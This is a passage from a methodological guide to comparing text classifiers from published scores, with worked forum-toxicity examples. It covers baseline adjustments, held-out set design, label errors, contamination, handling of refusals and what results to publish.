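Fazekas and Kovács also checked the 100 most cited papers on finding blood vessels in retinal images to see what happens when researchers rank methods by published scores. Most papers in the field use the same 20 test images, so their scores look comparable. But the useful part of each image is a disc, and the area outside it, about 30% of the pixels, is easy to recognise as containing no vessels. Some researchers counted only the pixels inside the disc and others counted all of them, often without saying so.

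The difference is large enough to decide a ranking. If a method has an accuracy of 0.940 inside the disc and gets every pixel outside it right, its accuracy over the whole image is 0.958.

The consistency tests could usually identify whether a paper's scores covered all pixels or only some, because the two choices imply different numbers of negatives. About 30% of the papers had scores that fitted neither choice. In the rest, scores were higher when researchers had counted all pixels. The papers had compared and ranked scores without regard to this difference, so the rankings favoured methods scored on all pixels.

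A smaller check covered ten highly cited papers on classifying skin images, seven of which gave enough detail to test. Of their 139 sets of scores, 30 were inconsistent, 24 of them from two papers. One paper had averaged recall across classes, weighted by class size, which gives the same number as accuracy. Fazekas and Kovács tried several explanations for the other paper's results, but none made them possible. Later papers still cite such results when they rank methods.

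These examples come from medicine, but the same arithmetic applies to text classifiers. If a toxicity test set included unlabelled messages and counted them as harmless, it would have extra negatives, like the pixels outside the disc. The tests can detect a difference in counts, but not in how hard the texts are to classify.

### Indirect comparison through a baseline

Sebastiani (2002), in *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, distinguishes two ways to compare classifiers. In a direct comparison, the same researchers usually run both classifiers on the same collection. In an indirect comparison, the classifiers run on different collections, but at least one baseline classifier has run on both. The baseline's scores give an idea of which collection is harder. Sebastiani considers indirect comparison less reliable because different teams may prepare the texts or tune their classifiers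 differently.

Suppose the papers on A and B both report scores for the same word-list filter, which has a recall of 0.60 and a true negative rate of 0.95 on each test set. The filter's F1 is 0.585 on A's test set and 0.727 on B's.

- The filter scores 0.142 lower on A's set. Subtracting this from B's F1 of 0.842 gives a predicted F1 of 0.700 for B on A's set, just below A's 0.711.
- The filter's F1 falls short of a perfect score by 0.415 on A's set and by 0.273 on B's. A closes 30% of this gap and B closes 42%, so by this method B seems better.

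The two adjustments give different winners, and the first estimates B's score poorly. If B's rates stay the same, its F1 on A's set would be 0.593, not 0.700. B raises more false alarms than the filter, so its F1 drops more when harmless messages become more common.

Real classifiers' scores don't all drop by the same amount either. Sebastiani collected published results on several versions of the Reuters collection. Five classifiers ran on both the ModApte and ModLewis splits of its first release, and the table gives their micro-averaged break-even scores.

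| Classifier | ModApte | ModLewis | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocchio | 0.748 | 0.660 | 0.088 |
| Ripper | 0.811 | 0.683 | 0.128 |
| SleepingExperts | 0.759 | 0.753 | 0.006 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.852 | 0.690 | 0.162 |
| Word matching | 0.310 | 0.150 | 0.160 |

All five classifiers score lower on ModLewis, at least partly because 58% of its test stories are unlabelled. But the drop ranges from 0.006 to 0.162. It varies even among the first three classifiers, which the same two researchers tested, so the differences are not just between research teams.

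Suppose a reader knew only Ripper's score on ModApte (0.811) and SleepingExperts' on ModLewis (0.753), and used Rocchio as the baseline. Adding Rocchio's drop of 0.088 to SleepingExperts' score gives a predicted 0.841 on ModApte, which is higher than Ripper's score. SleepingExperts actually scored 0.759 there, well below Ripper. More baselines wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because the drops for Rocchio, k-nearest neighbours and word matching range from 0.088 to 0.162, which includes Ripper's drop but not SleepingExperts'.

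Ripper and SleepingExperts rank in a different order on the two splits, so no adjustment can produce a single ranking that holds for both. The order changes again on the ModApte split of the cleaned-up release, where SleepingExperts leads 0.827 to 0.820. A baseline can show that one collection is harder, but not how much harder it is for another classifier.

### Using a baseline as a floor

A baseline is safer to use within a single collection, where it shows what a classifier could score without reading the texts. For two classes, a reader can calculate that score from the prevalence alone, but items with several labels need a different rule.

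Metz, Spolaôr and colleagues proposed a simple baseline in *Comparing published multi-label classifier performance measures* (2015). It gives every item the most common labels in the collection, and the number of labels is the average per item, rounded to a whole number. Emails in the Enron collection have 3.4 labels on average, so every email gets the three most common labels.

To find out how published classifiers compare with this rule, they searched nine databases and kept 64 papers that used identical, publicly available data. They took the results for the ten most common datasets and eight measures. Of the 5,342 published values, 12.8% were no better than the rule. The share ranged from 0.6% on a music dataset to 43.0% on an image dataset. It was 15% across the four text datasets and 25% on Enron. Few papers explained their very poor results.

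On Enron, the rule that ignores the input has an F1 of 0.42, calculated for each email and then averaged, while published values range from 0.14 to 0.61. On the music dataset, the rule has an F1 of 0.30 and the best classifier has 0.70. An F1 of 0.40 is therefore worse than the rule's score on Enron but better than its score on the music dataset.

A classifier that scores below the floor isn't always useless. Some measures conflict, so a classifier designed to get an item's complete set of labels right may do badly on a measure that rewards partly correct answers. The sample leaves out most work on text, including studies that used Reuters, because researchers had processed the texts in different ways without publishing the final data. The 12.8% may therefore not hold for text classifiers in general.

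### What a reader may conclude

When nobody can rerun the models, the published scores may support a ranking, a range or no conclusion. The table gives a rule for deciding which, with classifiers A and B as examples. The intervals combine the standard errors of both classifiers' rates.

| Conclusion | When it is justified | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An order | The reader can recover recall and the true negative rate for both classifiers, and the interval for the difference excludes zero at every prevalence of interest | A has higher precision than B. At 10% prevalence, the lead is 0.25, with an interval of about 0.08 to 0.42 |
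| A range | The reader can recover the rates or limits on them, but the interval includes zero or the order depends on the prevalence | At 10% prevalence, A's lead in F1 is between about −0.02 and 0.26 |
| Nothing | The papers give only F1, their scores fail every plausible consistency check, or they define the classes differently | Both papers print only "F1", 0.711 and 0.842 |

The first two rows also require each classifier to have the same rates on the other's messages, so a reader who ranks the classifiers by precision should state that condition. Comparing two classifiers indirectly through a baseline is not enough to rank them, because the resulting order can be wrong, as it was for Ripper and SleepingExperts.

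## Build a shared held-out set and report results on it

Running all the classifiers on the same held-out texts makes most of the adjustments described so far unnecessary. A forum can label some of its own messages for this, and a research field can agree on a common set. Either way, someone has to decide which texts the set should represent, how many to label, and how to keep the scores trustworthy as people use the set.

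### Choose the population before the items

The makers of a test set should write down the population its scores are meant to describe, such as "all messages posted on this forum next year", and sample as close to that population as they can. A convenient archive can be a poor substitute. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, examined a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 types, such as letters and invoices, all from litigation against US tobacco companies. Of 34 papers that classified these pages, 29 tested only on pages from that archive.

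On 1,002 pages from other sources, the accuracy of BERT, which uses only a page's text, fell from 92.3% to 86.6%. LayoutLMv3, which also uses the layout and image, fell from 94.8% to 83.7%, making BERT the more accurate model. Most of LayoutLMv3's drop came from handwritten pages. After training on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 reached 97.2% on the new pages, against 91.7% for BERT. The archive's own test pages did not reveal the weakness because they contained the same kinds of labelling errors as the training pages.

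The tobacco collection also came without definitions of its 16 types, so nobody could say whether a cheque belonged under "budget" or "invoice". Annotators and later users of the set need written definitions with rules for borderline cases.

The number of items to label depends on the rarest class that matters. If a classifier's recall on toxic messages is 0.70, a test set with 100 toxic messages gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, and one with 400 gives about 4.5. If 1% of messages are toxic, a random sample needs about 10,000 messages to include 100 toxic ones and about 40,000 to include 400. One of the Turkish datasets described below has 1,683 test items for 187 classes, an average of nine per class.

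### Natural or balanced proportions

A random sample has natural class proportions, so accuracy, precision and F1 need no adjustment. It is the better choice unless the class of interest is so rare that labelling enough examples would cost too much. In that case, the forum can oversample toxic messages. Since it doesn't know which messages are toxic before they are labelled, it has to choose them using a rough signal, such as a word-list filter, and record how likely each message was to enter the sample.

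Suppose the forum had 100,000 messages last month and labels 1,000 of them, 500 that the filter flagged and 500 that it didn't. Each sampled message gets a weight equal to the number of messages it represents.

| Group | Messages | Sampled | Weight | Toxic in sample | Caught by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 150 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 95,000 | 500 | 190 | 2 | 0 |

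Without weights, 15.2% of messages seem to be toxic and A's recall is 120 / 152 = 0.789. With weights, there are 150 × 10 + 2 × 190 = 1,880 toxic messages, or 1.9%, and A's recall is 1,200 / 1,880 = 0.638. The unweighted recall is too high because the filter finds the obvious cases, which A also finds. Adjusting only for prevalence would not correct this, because the toxic messages in the sample are easier to detect than toxic messages in general.

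The weighted figure is uncertain, though. If A had caught one of the two unflagged toxic messages, its recall would have been 0.739. The forum should therefore label more of the unflagged messages. It should also avoid using A or B as the filter, because the sample would then contain too many of the toxic messages that whichever classifier it used can find.

### Fix the files and rerun the baselines

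Every item needs a permanent identifier, and every release of the set needs a version number. The files should also contain the exact text that the classifiers receive. The tobacco collection consists of images, so each research team chose its own software to extract the text. Larson and Leach trained the same models on the output of two such programs:

| Model | Tesseract | Textract |
|---|---|---|
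| BERT | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| LayoutLM | 89.4% | 93.5% |

LayoutLM is better than BERT with either OCR program. But if one paper used BERT with Textract and another used LayoutLM with Tesseract, BERT would seem better by 3.1 points.

Türker, Kızıloğlu and colleagues (2025), in *TabiBERT*, faced a similar problem with Turkish. The developers of one earlier language model had tested it on splits of their own, and those of another had used cross-validation, so their results were not comparable. Türker and colleagues assembled 27 datasets for eight kinds of task into a benchmark called TabiBench and applied the same rules to all of them:

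- If a dataset already has training, validation and test parts, keep them.
- If it has only training and test parts, take a validation set as large as the test set out of the training data.
- If it has only training and validation parts, use the validation part for testing and take a new one out of the training data.
- If it has only validation and test parts, divide the validation part 80/20 into training and validation sets.
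- If it has no parts, divide it 70/15/15 at random.

They stratified the new splits by class and published them, then tuned five models, including the earlier ones, over the same 16 combinations of settings. They chose the best combination on the validation set and used the test set once per model. In text classification, the three best Turkish models had macro F1 scores between 83.42 and 84.25, so most of the apparent progress in this area is small.

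TabiBench still has weaknesses. Its text classification score weights four datasets by test-set size, which ranges from 150 to 35,275 items. Product reviews make up 94% of the total, so the score barely reflects performance on news or hate speech. Each final score comes from only one training run. The same team built the benchmark and one of the competing models, and it acknowledges that it did not publish a dated copy of the splits before testing. The third rule also turns items that earlier developers could have used for tuning into test items.

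The baselines should include simple methods, which sometimes match newer ones. Reusens, Stevens and colleagues ran 11 methods on 20 datasets in *Evaluating Text Classification*. An older type of neural network ranked first overall, but not significantly ahead of logistic regression or RoBERTa, and simple methods ranked first for topics and fake news. The researchers judged that only seven of 38 earlier papers had published their code, provided all their data and explained their settings, so copying baselines from such papers would have been less informative.

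For prompted language models, equal tuning includes the prompt. Larson and Leach gave Llama 4 Maverick definitions written for the tobacco collection, and its accuracy rose by 6.2 points. Dictionary definitions made no significant difference, and neither did the tobacco definitions when the pages came from other sources. A model that gets a collection's own definitions therefore has an advantage on that collection, so either all the models should get them or none should.

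### Keep a protected portion apart from validation

In *AutoTail-BSFGM*, Xiang, Yang and Shen (2026) set aside part of their data as a "lockbox" and used it only after finalizing their method, because a gain on the validation set may be partly luck. The method changes how a language model is trained to improve its results on rare disciplines of Chinese research papers. They compared it with ordinary training of the same model, MacBERT, on abstracts and on titles.

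| Task | Portion | Gain in accuracy (points) | Only new method right | Only baseline right | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | Validation | 0.83 | 97 | 67 | 0.023 |
| Abstracts | Lockbox | 0.49 | 78 | 64 | 0.275 |
| Titles | Validation | 0.70 | 72 | 51 | 0.071 |
| Titles | Lockbox | −0.08 | 45 | 47 | 0.917 |

The gain is smaller in the lockbox both times, as expected if the choices had favoured the validation set. Chance could also explain this, because the lockboxes have only 960 abstracts and 800 titles. The counts also pool three training runs on the same items, which makes all the p-values too low. Because of the lockbox results, the researchers do not claim better accuracy on titles. They claim only that the method treats the classes more evenly, since balanced accuracy on titles rose by 1.22 points even in the lockbox.

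### When many people reuse one test set

Scores on a protected portion also become less reliable if developers consult it repeatedly, because they keep the changes that happen to suit its items. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this effect with 36,000 trained models on two image tasks and three text tasks from GLUE. For each model type, they split the data randomly 30 times and tried 30 settings on each split. They then picked the best setting once by its validation score and once by its test score.

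On MRPC, a paraphrase task, picking by test score gave a higher result in 87% of the runs. The average gain was about as large as the normal variation between runs, and on the image tasks it was about half as large. The ranking of the models hardly changed when all of them were tuned the same way. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set may be fairly harmless if everyone does it, and that researchers should admit it. (The developers of BERT and RoBERTa chose models and reported results on the same GLUE data.) But in published comparisons, often not every method is tuned this way, and only the new one may have been. The study's thirty settings are also far fewer than a field tries over several years.

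The evidence on reusing a test set many times is fairly reassuring for leaderboards that report a single score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle contests that found little severe overfitting. One explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far. A leaderboard rule called the Ladder enforces this by updating the published best score only when a submission beats it by a sufficient margin. Under this rule, the required test set size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

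Allouah and Duchi prove that this protection weakens when a leaderboard lets users rank models by many criteria, because more submissions can then rank first by at least one of them. In the worst case, the necessary test set size grows with the square root of the number of submissions. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When the feedback was a single score, this entry ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. When the feedback gave results for each task, this happened in 95.2% of trials. They leave open how often the problem arises in practice, where ordinary developers don't submit entries this way.

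A host can limit the number of submissions, show only one score while the set is in use and draw a fresh sample every year. Running the old classifiers on the fresh sample shows whether their ranking still holds. Two-class sets probably need these precautions most, since *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites work showing that having more classes limits how much reuse can inflate a score.

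### Label errors

Random label errors make classifiers look more alike. If a share e of the labels in a two-class set is wrong at random, the expected gap in accuracy shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. With 10% wrong labels, true accuracies of 0.900 and 0.880 would appear as 0.820 and 0.804.

Systematic label errors can reverse a ranking. Seven students working for Larson and Leach checked all 400,000 labels in the tobacco collection over about two years. They found that 10.5% were wrong, with error rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. About half of the mislabelled pages fitted none of the 16 types, and most of the others belonged to a different type. The table shows how corrections affected the accuracy of LayoutLMv3 and of a support vector machine that uses word counts and ready-made image features.

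| Training labels | Test labels | LayoutLMv3 | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| Original | Corrected | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Corrected | Corrected | 97.5% | 97.1% |

LayoutLMv3 had learned the label errors more thoroughly than a support vector machine that used only words. On the 1,166 test pages that received a new label, LayoutLMv3 predicted the old one 75.8% of the time, compared with 56.8% for the support vector machine. These predictions had counted as correct under the original labels.

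Few teams can check every label, but language models can help choose which ones to review. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used several language models to relabel samples from four factual-consistency datasets, then had experts review the items where the models disagreed with the original labels. Between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original labels were wrong. The true rates could be higher, because nobody reviewed the labels the models agreed with. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the disagreements were due to errors in the original labels.

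Checking labels only where a model appears wrong can also inflate its corrected score. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) found that 13 of GPT-4o's 31 apparent errors were annotators' errors, but warns against simply adding these to its accuracy, since some of its "correct" answers may match wrong labels.

Comparing two classifiers takes less work. On the forum's 1,000 shared messages, A and B gave different labels to only 70. A was right on 45 of these and B on 25. With two classes, correcting the reference label of any other message changes both classifiers' results equally, so the gap in accuracy depends only on those 70. If a recheck reversed the reference labels for 10 of A's 45 and 5 of B's 25, the counts would become 40 and 30, and A's lead would fall from 2 points to 1. The person who rechecks the messages should not know which classifier gave which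 label. To correct the accuracies themselves, the forum would also need to check a random sample of the remaining 930.

### Test items in pretraining data

The test items may have been in a language model's pretraining data, the very large collection of text it was first trained on. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit that found more than 16% of MMLU was contaminated in this way for Llama 2. For most current models, nobody outside the company that trained them can check. *CoreEval* (2025) makes this point about datasets for sentiment, stance and emotion, and adds that searches for matching strings miss paraphrased items.

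Withholding the test labels helps, but they can still leak. The official test labels of SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, are not public, but *DCR* (2025), which deliberately trained models on test items to study contamination, used a labelled copy from Hugging Face. Training data can also include the test texts without their labels. In 22 of the 34 papers on the tobacco collection, researchers pretrained their models on the archive that supplied the test pages, or on data derived from it.

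Contamination distorts a comparison only if it helps some models more than others. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared how 47 public models answered original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, and found that contamination raised scores but rarely changed the ranking. These benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so the result may not carry over to toxicity labels. It also covers only language models. If the forum compares a language model with a word-count classifier trained on the forum's own messages, any contamination would inflate only the language model's score.

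The best remedy is to test on messages written after the newest model's training data ends. The forum can also report scores for older and newer messages separately. If only one model scores much lower on the newer messages, that would suggest contamination, although a change of topics could have the same effect.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Language models sometimes refuse to label a text or give an unreadable answer. Dropping these cases leaves each model with its own test set, and the share dropped can vary widely between models. Larson and Leach ran four language models on 38,377 pages with three different prompts. The model gpt-oss-20b gave an unreadable answer to at least one prompt on 9 pages, while Mistral 7B did so on 2,771, or 7.2%. Dropping those pages raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points.

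Missing answers are rarely a random sample. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked models to judge people as good or bad, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined on ethical grounds. In toxicity detection, a model may well refuse to classify the most toxic messages.

Suppose the forum also tests C, a language model, on its 1,000 messages. C gives readable answers for 920 messages, 846 of them correct, and refuses the other 80, of which 60 are toxic. A labels 900 of the 1,000 correctly, including 56 of the 80 that C refused.

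| Treatment of C's refusals | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of C |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them for C only | 0.900 | 0.920 |
| Compare only the 920 messages that both answered | 0.917 | 0.920 |
| Count them as errors | 0.900 | 0.846 |
| Treat them as "toxic" | 0.900 | 0.906 |

The first row is misleading because C skips 80 messages that are harder than average. The second is a fair comparison but leaves out the messages C refuses. Counting refusals as errors is the safest default. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of medical exam questions, does this so that all models are scored on the same number of items and none can gain by skipping hard ones. *TIPS* (2026) does the same for accuracy and macro F1, and reports the share of valid answers separately. The last row would be right for a forum that hides every message C refuses, but its staff should choose that rule before they see the results.

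Recording why an answer is missing also helps. *JudgeSense* (2026) separates refusals from malformed answers and warns that AI companies' systems mark refusals in different ways. Software that recognises only one company's marker would miss all refusals by other companies' models. *JudgeSense* reports one result for the items that every model answered and another that includes refusals.

### What to publish

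A single score answers one question, while the files behind it let other people answer their own.

| Publish | What others can then calculate |
|---|---|
| Each item's identifier and predicted label | Paired tests against a later classifier, and new scores after label corrections |
| Each item's classifier score | Results at other thresholds, and ROC-AUC |
| Confusion matrix | Any score based on counts, including at another prevalence |
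| Class counts and sampling weights | Baselines, intervals for each class and estimates for the whole population |
| Threshold and the rule for choosing it | The predicted labels from the classifier scores, and results for another classifier under the same rule |
| Averaging rule, including absent classes | The same F1 from the confusion matrix |
| Intervals and the method behind them | The standard error, for a rough comparison with results from a separate test set |
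| Split files, version, and codes for authors and threads | Results for new classifiers on the same items, checks for leakage and intervals that allow for related texts |
| Raw text of refusals and unreadable answers | Accuracy under a different rule for missing answers |

The first row is the most useful, and papers omit it most often. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) checked 16 sources that claimed a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None had released the item-level results needed to repeat the comparison, although such a file is only a few megabytes. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for making these releases the norm, and its repository contains more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items.

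Releasing everything conflicts with keeping the test labels secret. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, publishes the inputs, questions and scoring code but keeps the correct answers on its server. Developers can still publish their predictions, but they shouldn't publish which ones were correct, because in a two-class problem that reveals every label. The host can run the paired tests on request and release the labels when a new set replaces the old one.
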